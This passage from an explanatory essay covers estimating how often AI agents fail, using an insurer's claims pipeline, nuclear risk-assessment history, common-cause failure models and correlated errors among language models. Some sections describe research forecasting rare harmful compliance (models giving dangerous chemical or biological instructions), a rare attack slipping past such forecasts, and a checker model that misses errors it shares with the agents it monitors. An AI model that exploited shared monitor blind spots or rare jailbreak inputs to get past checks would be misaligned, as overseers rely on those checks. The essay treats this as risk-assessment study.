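| Claude Opus 5.5, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |

An average error rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. The GPT-5 agent succeeded in about 58% of single runs. If it had the same 58% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.4% of tasks ten times in a row. It solved 36% ten times in a row, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. It never solved about 22% of tasks, and its results on the remaining 42% varied from run to run.

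When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned off random sampling in three smaller models, the results still varied between runs. Two models became more reliable and one became less reliable, but each still solved fewer tasks three times out of three than it solved in an average run. Rewriting the instructions to make the goal explicit helped more consistently, raising the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the same share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%.

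The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. It found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on open-ended research tasks. Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. The comparison used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, which limits how far its results apply.

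Results from *APIFlow-Bench* are more encouraging. For the strongest group of models, the score for succeeding on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average score, while for one small model it was 26 points below. Good models may therefore be quite repeatable on well-structured work, such as parts of claims handling. Aircraft emergencies seem to be harder. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 emergency procedures three times, and about 31% of the model–task pairs produced both successes and failures.

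Repeatability has to be considered alongside accuracy. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent that fails the same way every time is perfectly consistent. If the insurer's first agent misread a new hospital form every time, it could do more damage in a day than an agent that made scattered mistakes.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

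These tests measure failures common enough to appear within a few runs. For much rarer ones, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst case among many thousands of requests from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a dangerous request every time anyone tries it and still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of complying. For some behaviours, researchers can calculate that chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words.

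They first find this probability, *p*, for every request in the sample and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the plotted points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to estimate the scores of rarer requests. In an invented example, one request in 100 scores at least −2.6 (a probability of about 1.4 in a million), and one in 1,000 scores at least −2.0 (about 0.06%). The line rises by 0.6 for each tenfold step, so one request in 100,000 should score at least −0.8 (about 11%). A sample in which the model almost never misbehaves can therefore imply that a large deployment will contain a request that often makes it misbehave.

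Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using 100,000 computer-generated requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

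Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Estimating a rate this way takes many samples when bad answers are rare, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter the model so that it gives bad answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then weight each bad answer down by how much likelier the alteration made it. If half the answers are bad and each is 5,000 times likelier than before, the original rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about that size. However, the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an insurer renting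 a model would normally lack.

The forecast by Jones and colleagues assumes that the sample and the later requests come from the same distribution, and that the top scores keep following the straight line far beyond the sample. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The researchers also built a test in which a rare, especially effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of the requests. A sample of 44 requests usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

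Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. However, they tested it on models much smaller than today's leading ones, and the training needs examples of the rare inputs or something like them. They argue that common inputs may reveal almost nothing about how a model handles rare ones. If so, no forecast based on common inputs alone can work. For example, if the hospital chain introduces its new form next month, none of the claims the insurer replays from last month will be on it.

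## Combining components into a probability for the whole

Once the insurer's analyst has an error rate for each agent, the next step is to combine them. The standard method is *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which analysts break a system failure into component failures and combine their probabilities. They usually draw a *fault tree*, which works backward from a failure to its causes, and an *event tree*, which works forward from a disturbance to its possible outcomes.

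### A fault tree for one claim

The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, a customer receiving a wrong decision, at the top of the fault tree. This happens only if at least one of the four working agents makes an error and the checker misses it. The analyst joins these two conditions with an AND gate because both must hold. An OR gate joins the four agents' errors because any one of them satisfies the first condition.

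```
Customer receives a wrong decision
  AND
   |-- At least one agent makes an error
   |     OR
   |      |-- Agent 1 misreads the documents     1%
   |      |-- Agent 2 misjudges the cover        1%
   |      |-- Agent 3 miscalculates the amount   1%
   |      |-- Agent 4 sends the wrong order      1%
   |-- Checker misses the error                 10%
```

Each agent handles a claim correctly with probability 0.99, so all four do so with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.9606. The other 3.94% of claims contain at least one error. The checker misses a tenth of these, so 0.39% of customers receive a wrong decision, or about 39 a day if there are 10,000 claims.

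Multiplying the four 0.99s assumes that the agents make errors independently. The OR gate's result depends fairly little on this assumption. The share of claims containing an error would be 1% if the agents always failed on the same claims and 4% if they never did. The AND gate's result depends much more on the assumption behind multiplying by 10%, which is that the checker is equally likely to miss any error, whichever agent made it. If the checker missed every error, the insurer would send out 394 wrong decisions a day.

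The tree also assumes that no agent corrects an earlier agent's error, that the checker never spoils a correct decision, and that the error rates from testing still hold for today's claims. It counts every decision as either right or wrong, so a payment that is off by a dollar counts the same as one that is off by a million. Finally, it assumes that customers can receive wrong decisions only in the ways it includes. This is false, because late referrals from a hospital could produce 1,200 wrong refusals without any agent making an error.

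The average is 39 whether or not the claims are independent, but the spread around it depends on whether they are. If they are independent, the daily total would fall between about 27 and 52 on 95% of days, and the probability of a large failure, meaning 1,000 wrong decisions in a day, would have about a thousand zeros after the decimal point. No insurer should believe that number, because the analyst has assumed that an error on one claim makes an error on the next no more likely, which effectively rules out a cascade.

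### An event tree for a bad day

An event tree can describe the day a hospital chain changes its forms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large chains together make four such changes a year and that the first agent misreads one new form in 20. The checker then misses the problem 90% of the time, and in half of the remaining cases staff stop the letters before 1,000 wrong refusals go out.

| First agent reads the new form | Checker | Staff stop the letters in time | Result | Times per year |
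|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | – | – | No harm | 3.80 |
| Wrongly | Notices | – | A delay | 0.02 |
| Wrongly | Misses | Yes | Fewer than 1,000 wrong refusals | 0.09 |
| Wrongly | Misses | No | Large failure | 0.09 |

The last row gives a rate of 4 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 per year, or one large failure about every 11 years. The checker's miss rate is 90% here rather than 10% because a misread date leaves the file consistent. Each probability in an event tree assumes that the earlier steps on its path have happened, so analysts can account for such a dependence if they know about it.

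The estimate for the same five agents is therefore either practically no chance of a large failure or one every 11 years, depending on whether it accounts for changes to hospital forms. The second estimate is also uncertain because the insurer may have to guess how often the first agent will misread a changed form, even if it has records of how often forms change. If the agent misreads one in five, a large failure would happen about every three years.

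### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers were multiplying failure probabilities for nuclear reactors before they had a systematic way to do it. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 General Electric estimate that the company's reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would have to fail, each of which would fail only once in 100 years. Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if no shared cause can disable two subsystems at once.

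In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to make a more careful estimate. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task mind-boggling. Direct experience was little help because American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 *reactor-years* (one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. By the rule of three, this record was compatible with a rate as high as one meltdown in 67 reactor-years.

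For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team used event trees to set out thousands of possible accident paths. They then used fault trees and data on pumps, pipes, valves, operators and maintenance to estimate how often the safety systems on each path would fail. The study took three years and cost about $4 million.

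The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 American reactors they expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. They thought that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because a disaster also required a large release of radioactivity, unfavourable weather and many people nearby. After calculating 140,000 combinations of these three factors, they put the chance of an accident that would kill at least 1,000 people soon afterwards at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors. They noted that a meteor was about as likely to kill that many Americans. They estimated that their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

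Critics attacked these calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group endorsed fault trees and event trees as sound but found the study's error bounds "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, which could have made the estimate too low, but had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which could have made it too high.

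One of the review's examples is a set of three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the chance that all three would fail was one in a trillion. If one in every 100 failures made the other two rods fail as well, the chance was one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these figures (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason for the choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

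The team had also studied only two reactors in detail before applying the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely in the calculations.

Even the study's defenders agreed that it was too confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* estimates that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right although nobody could measure whether they were.

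The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the review and disavowed the study's executive summary. Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history, that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was then dead for two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of cooling water and operators' mistakes as important contributors to the risk, and the accident involved both. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

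The accident supported the study's list of weaknesses more than its main estimate. By 1978, the largest American reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years. If meltdowns occurred on average once every 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within that time would have been about 1.5%. This suggests that the true rate was higher, although one accident can't show by how much.

### Predicted and observed core damage

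More accidents have happened since then. Raju counts eight at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut off cooling to several reactors in 2011.

Others have counted differently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide, collects several estimates, including two that Cochran published in 2011. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a later total. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents.

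| Count | What it includes | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | "Major" accidents | 2 | over 20,000 | about 10,000 |
| Siu and colleagues | US light-water reactors only | 1 | about 3,840 | about 3,840 |
| Raju | Significant melting, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | about 2,500 |
| Raju | Significant melting, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | about 1,900 |
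| Visualizing Energy | Any core damage, Fukushima as one | 10 | over 19,000 | about 1,900 |
| Cochran | Power reactors, including early prototypes | 11 | 14,400 | about 1,300 |
| Cochran | Boiling-water reactors with two types of containment | 3 | 1,900 | about 630 |

The highest rate in the table is about 16 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from how severe an accident must be to count and whether early reactors are included. Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years, which is right for estimating an average rate per reactor. But one tsunami struck all three, so they provide less evidence about that rate than three unrelated accidents would.

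Raju compares the record with the manufacturers' own PRAs for three newer designs. Areva predicted one core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse one in about 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's nuclear power company gave one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Areva's rate implies about 0.01 accidents worldwide by 2012, but there were eight. Raju concludes that the PRA figures are almost certainly wrong, even if safety has improved exponentially. The calculation shows that reactors in general have not been that safe. It is weaker evidence about a new design, whose makers may have removed the faults behind earlier accidents, but the manufacturers have no comparable operating record to support their figures.

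The PRAs of American plants already in operation give much higher accident rates. Siu and colleagues found that the estimates averaged about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years and ranged from about one in 10,000 to one in 250,000. At the average rate, the chance of at least one accident in the American record of 3,840 reactor-years was about 17%, so Three Mile Island does not refute these estimates. It doesn't confirm them either, because Siu and colleagues calculated that a single accident in that record is compatible with rates from about one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250.

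Narrowing this range by waiting would take a very long time. To show that the rate is below one in 20,000, the operators of 100 reactors would need 600 years without an accident, and they would have changed or replaced the reactors long before then.

Including reactors from other countries provides more accidents to count, but the reactors differ more. Siu and colleagues object that a pooled rate treats all plants as *exchangeable*, as though they had the same design and operating conditions and never changed. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the highest PRA estimate is about 20 times the lowest, and plants have improved in many ways since 1979. An analyst must therefore choose between a small sample of similar plants and a larger sample of dissimilar ones.

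The best argument for building an estimate from components is that pumps and valves are more alike than whole plants are, and they fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Siu and colleagues report that the rates used in probabilistic risk assessments generally agreed with later operating records. The weakness is in what analysts leave out when they combine these rates. Rasmussen's team gave the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant only a cursory analysis, and detailed fire models came later. Many analysts concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study in 1990 showed that, under some conditions, a reactor that is shut down or running at low power can be about as likely to suffer core damage.

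Siu and colleagues estimate the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States at about one in 200 per year, the same as the 1975 estimate. They call the match largely coincidental because Rasmussen's team had not quantified the risk from fires and earthquakes in 1975. In older probabilistic risk assessments that reported uncertainty, the high estimate was typically at least ten times the low one. These ranges usually did not account for errors in the models or accidents nobody had listed.

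### Ranking weaknesses

Many practitioners say that critics expect the wrong thing from PRA, which is mainly useful for showing which weaknesses matter most. They consider the absolute probability secondary. Lewis and colleagues took much the same position in 1978, when they wanted the NRC to use PRA to set priorities for research and inspection but generally to avoid absolute probabilities unless the data were good enough.

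The insurer's fault tree shows why a ranking of improvements can be more reliable than an estimated total. Halving the checker's miss rate reduces the expected number of wrong decisions from 39 to 20 a day, while halving the first agent's error rate reduces it only to 35. If all four agents are wrong twice as often as they were in testing, the total rises to about 78, but halving the checker's miss rate still helps much more than halving the first agent's error rate.

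The NRC relies on the same reasoning when a plant's owner proposes a change. Analysts run the same model with and without the change and calculate the difference in core-damage frequency. Many of the model's errors affect both results, so they partly cancel. According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC considers an increase small if it is less than one in a million per reactor-year, and weighs the number alongside other evidence.

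However, a ranking also depends on what is in the tree. A better checker might catch twice as many ordinary errors and still pass the files with the wrong date. If the insurer is mainly worried about large failures, it would spend money in the wrong place by following the fault tree.

Some decisions also need an absolute number. An insurer can't set a premium from a ranking, and a regulator can't use one to decide whether a plant is safe enough to run. Raju gives the NRC's numerical goals as less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large release in a million. Siu and colleagues themselves reject the view that only the qualitative insights matter. They say a PRA describes what people currently know and does not predict the future, so an accident on a path rated unlikely does not necessarily prove the PRA wrong. That is fair, but it also means one accident will rarely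 show which of two estimates is better.

### Adapting the method to AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories that develop the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them.

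An engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet do this reliably with the inside of a neural network, whose behaviour may also change with each new release. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that starts instead with what an AI system can do, what it knows, which tools and permissions it has, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from the harms back to the features that make them possible. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions.

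The bands often span an order of magnitude, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. When data are sparse, a band is less misleading than a precise figure, but the uncertainty grows quickly when an analyst multiplies bands. If a path has four steps and each probability has a band this wide, the highest possible answer is 10,000 times the lowest.

Jackson and colleagues describe two other approaches, which researchers have applied mainly to cyberattacks by people using AI. In a *scenario model*, analysts choose a few representative attacks and estimate how often people attempt them, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They set a baseline from past attacks. Experts then use AI systems' scores on hacking tests to judge how much the systems would change each estimate. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range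 for the yearly damage.

Small differences in the probability assigned to each step can greatly change the result for the whole. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and must complete five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. About 31 attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, about 78 succeed. Few experts could reliably tell a 50% chance from a 60% one for an attack nobody has tried. Qualified experts are also scarce, so some researchers have used language models to make the estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the models making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

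In a *Bayesian network*, analysts draw arrows from causes to effects and give each event a table with its probability for every combination of causes. The insurer's network could include a node for whether a claim is on an unfamiliar form, with arrows to both the first agent's errors and the checker's misses. The analyst could then give both a higher probability on those claims and update the tables as audits come in. But a table doubles in length with each yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten of them needs 1,024 rows. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a customer's agent that reads a refusal, files again and gets another refusal.

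### What the workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on catastrophic misuse and some cases of people losing control of AI, but many of the problems they describe also apply to the insurer.

The most basic problem is that PRA requires analysts to list the ways a system can fail before they assign probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works well enough for reactors and aircraft, but not for general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for almost anything. The difference is partly one of degree, since Lewis and colleagues had already called a complete list conceptually impossible for a reactor. But Rasmussen's team could argue that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, so they could work backward from that one physical event. A general-purpose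 AI system has no similar event that must precede every serious harm. The insurer is somewhere in between. All its wrong decisions reach customers as letters or payments, so it can limit those without knowing every possible cause.

If the list of risks is incomplete, the total tends to be too low. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, which is true as long as analysts haven't overestimated the risks they did include. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe enough.

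Most current models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links takes a lot of work, since the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each additional estimate adds uncertainty, so a more detailed model can be less reliable than a simple one. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers, defenders and AI systems keep changing.

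The participants suggested ways to make progress without a complete model. Researchers could build several models with different assumptions and see whether the same safeguards rank highest in each, even if the totals differ. They could also test parts of a model in experiments, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

They did not find a way to validate a whole model. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The claims insurer has this problem only with its large failures. It can audit a day's 10,000 decisions and see whether about 39 are wrong. To check the estimate of one large failure every 11 years, it would have to run the same system for decades, but it will probably replace the language model within a year or two.

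## Allowing for failures that share a cause

The independent estimate of about 39 wrong decisions a day assumes that the checker misses one error in ten, whatever the error is. Suppose that all five agents run on the same language model, and that the checker cannot detect half of the other agents' errors because it would have made them itself. It still catches 90% of the rest, so it misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of all errors. Since 3.94% of claims contain an error, 0.0394 × 0.55, or 2.17%, of claims are decided wrongly. That is about 217 a day, more than five times the independent estimate, although no working agent has become less accurate.

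Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Several parts fail from one shared cause, so we can't simply multiply their separate failure rates. The number of wrong decisions depends on how much the agents' blind spots overlap, which the insurer has probably never measured. Every extra ten percentage points of overlap add about 35 wrong decisions a day. The test in which the checker caught 90% of errors may not reveal the overlap either. If the testers made faulty files by changing dates and amounts at random, they planted errors unlike the ones the agents make, so the checker was not especially likely to miss them.

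### The same average, a different risk

Shared causes can also bunch errors without changing the average. Two systems might each handle 10,000 claims a day and average 100 errors. In the first, every claim has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, so the daily number of errors has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The second system makes no errors on 99 days in 100, on average, and gets all 10,000 claims wrong on the other day.

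| | Scattered errors | Bunched errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors on a typical day | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Days a year with at least 1,000 errors | Practically none | 3 or 4 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial finds no errors | Practically none | 74% |

A 30-day trial covers 300,000 claims. If the bunched system gets through it without an error, the rule of three seems to show that its error rate is below one in 100,000, when the true rate is one in 100. An analyst who relied on that figure would be wrong to treat each claim as a separate observation. All the claims on a given day succeed or fail together, so the trial provides only 30 separate observations. The rule gives an upper bound of 10% a day when it is applied to days, which is correct but not much use to an insurer.

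### One fire, many safety systems

A nuclear reactor has several emergency cooling systems so that it can survive the loss of one. On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled all of these systems at one reactor and most of them at its neighbour (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

Workers had opened a sealed hole in a wall to pass more cables from a room below the control room into the reactor building. They stuffed it with temporary sealing material and used a candle flame to check for air leaks. According to NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), the material was highly combustible and caught fire. The plant deliberately kept the air pressure slightly higher on the workers' side, so the draught carried the fire through the wall. The workers fought the flames they could see and did not realise the fire was spreading on the other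 side.

The cables carried power and control signals for the safety systems and also for their backups. The fire burned for nearly six and a half hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. Operators cooled the first reactor by opening relief valves to lower its pressure, then feeding in water with pumps that normally did other jobs. An NRC reconstruction shows that the relief valves later failed closed, which cut off one of these pumps until workers repaired the valves. Normal shutdown cooling began at 9:10 the next morning.

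A rare shared cause can matter far more than separate failures that happen to coincide, as with the three control rods in the Reactor Safety Study. If a fire destroyed the cables to every cooling system in one emergency out of 100,000, all the systems would fail together at least that often, however reliable their pumps were.

The NRC's *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* (Woods, Salley and Nowlen, 2009) concedes that the design criteria for the Browns Ferry plant had not adequately considered fire as a cause of several failures at once. The systems had separate pipes and pumps, so only a map of the cable routes would have shown what they had in common. The NRC's review group observed in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it.

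### The beta factor

Once analysts know that important cables share a room, they can add a fire in that room to the fault tree as an event of its own. They also need an allowance for shared causes that nobody has listed, such as a faulty maintenance instruction that one crew applies to every pump. The simplest is the *beta-factor model*. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar parts at once. If each of two parts fails with probability *Q*, then

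P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)*Q*]² + β*Q*

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts to start and β is 5%, the first term is about 0.9 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. Both pumps therefore fail together about 51 times in a million attempts, compared with the one in a million found by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

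If failures are independent, adding a third identical pump cuts the probability that all the pumps fail to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model, the probability stays at about 50 in a million because a shared cause disables the third pump too. This probability is nearly proportional to β, so an analyst who underestimates β by a factor of three underestimates the probability of system failure by almost the same factor.

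Nuclear analysts take such values mainly from operating records. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how analysts use it. They prefer a more detailed relative of the beta factor, the *alpha factor*, which also allows for causes that disable only some of the parts in a group. It is the share of failure events in which exactly *k* parts fail:

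α*ₖ* = *nₖ* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₘ*)

Here *nₖ* is the number of events that disabled *k* of the group's *m* parts. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07%, so about 107 of every 10,000 failure events disable both pumps. Those 107 events account for 214 of the 10,107 individual pump failures, so β is about 2.1%.

That average covers causes with very different values of α₂, which is 1.52% for design faults, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes, which include fire and smoke. An analyst who knows that one pump failed because of smoke would therefore underestimate the danger to the other by using the average. But splitting the records by cause leaves fewer events in each group, and Ma and colleagues currently favour estimates by type of component.

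Records of common-cause failures are also becoming scarcer. American plants averaged 32.8 such events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder to make and may need a new method. For Britain's gas-cooled reactors, Rowlands and El-Shanawany suggest in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* that international databases can supply data on parts also used in water-cooled reactors, but data on parts found only in gas-cooled reactors must come from another source.

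β is harder for the insurer to estimate than for either country's nuclear industry, because the insurer has no record of similar agents failing together and its supplier's next model update could change β.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so running both does not protect against them. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate programmers write several versions from the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. Airbus used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its A310 aircraft. Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Many calculations of the benefit assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

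John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

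Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers gave each one a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Of the 23 that succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, six never failed, and the worst program overall failed on slightly less than 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 inputs with two or more failures. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

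Some programs' failures overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of those. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

The students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same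 places.

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed roughly once in a million, so multiplying the individual failure probabilities underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The criticism and the reply

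Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students in it had programmed casually, that 200 tests were far too few, and that the specification was too short to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and his former student Michael Lyu also cited their own experiment, in which six programs were written in six languages and identical faults were rare.

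In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that finding few identical faults does not show that programs fail independently. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and the UCLA papers did not report a statistical test of how often this happened. After each author had tested their own program, the 200 tests only checked that it was fit to enter the experiment. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room for diversity than the short specification did.

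The best evidence for their side is that other researchers reproduced the result. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected 20 programs from four universities, ran them on 921,000 inputs and again found that the failures were not independent.

The critics had a better point about what counts as failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failing whenever two of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Mark Joseph, another former student, objected that a voter would detect the disagreement and not give a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. A railway can turn its signals red and an insurer can hold a claim for a person to examine, but an aircraft in flight often needs an answer.

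Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program and did not say that N-version programming was useless. Their result shows that analysts cannot assume independence, but it does not provide a β for other software. For the most demanding systems, no experiment could provide one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability, because joint failures would be so rare that the tests would take impossibly long, as they do for a single program.

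### Language models that agree on the wrong answer

N-version programming used to be limited mostly to safety-critical work because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Companies also use one model to check another, as the insurer does. Both practices work better if different models make different mistakes.

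*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the first, which usually offered more choices, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

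Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer would have gained almost no diversity by using both. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

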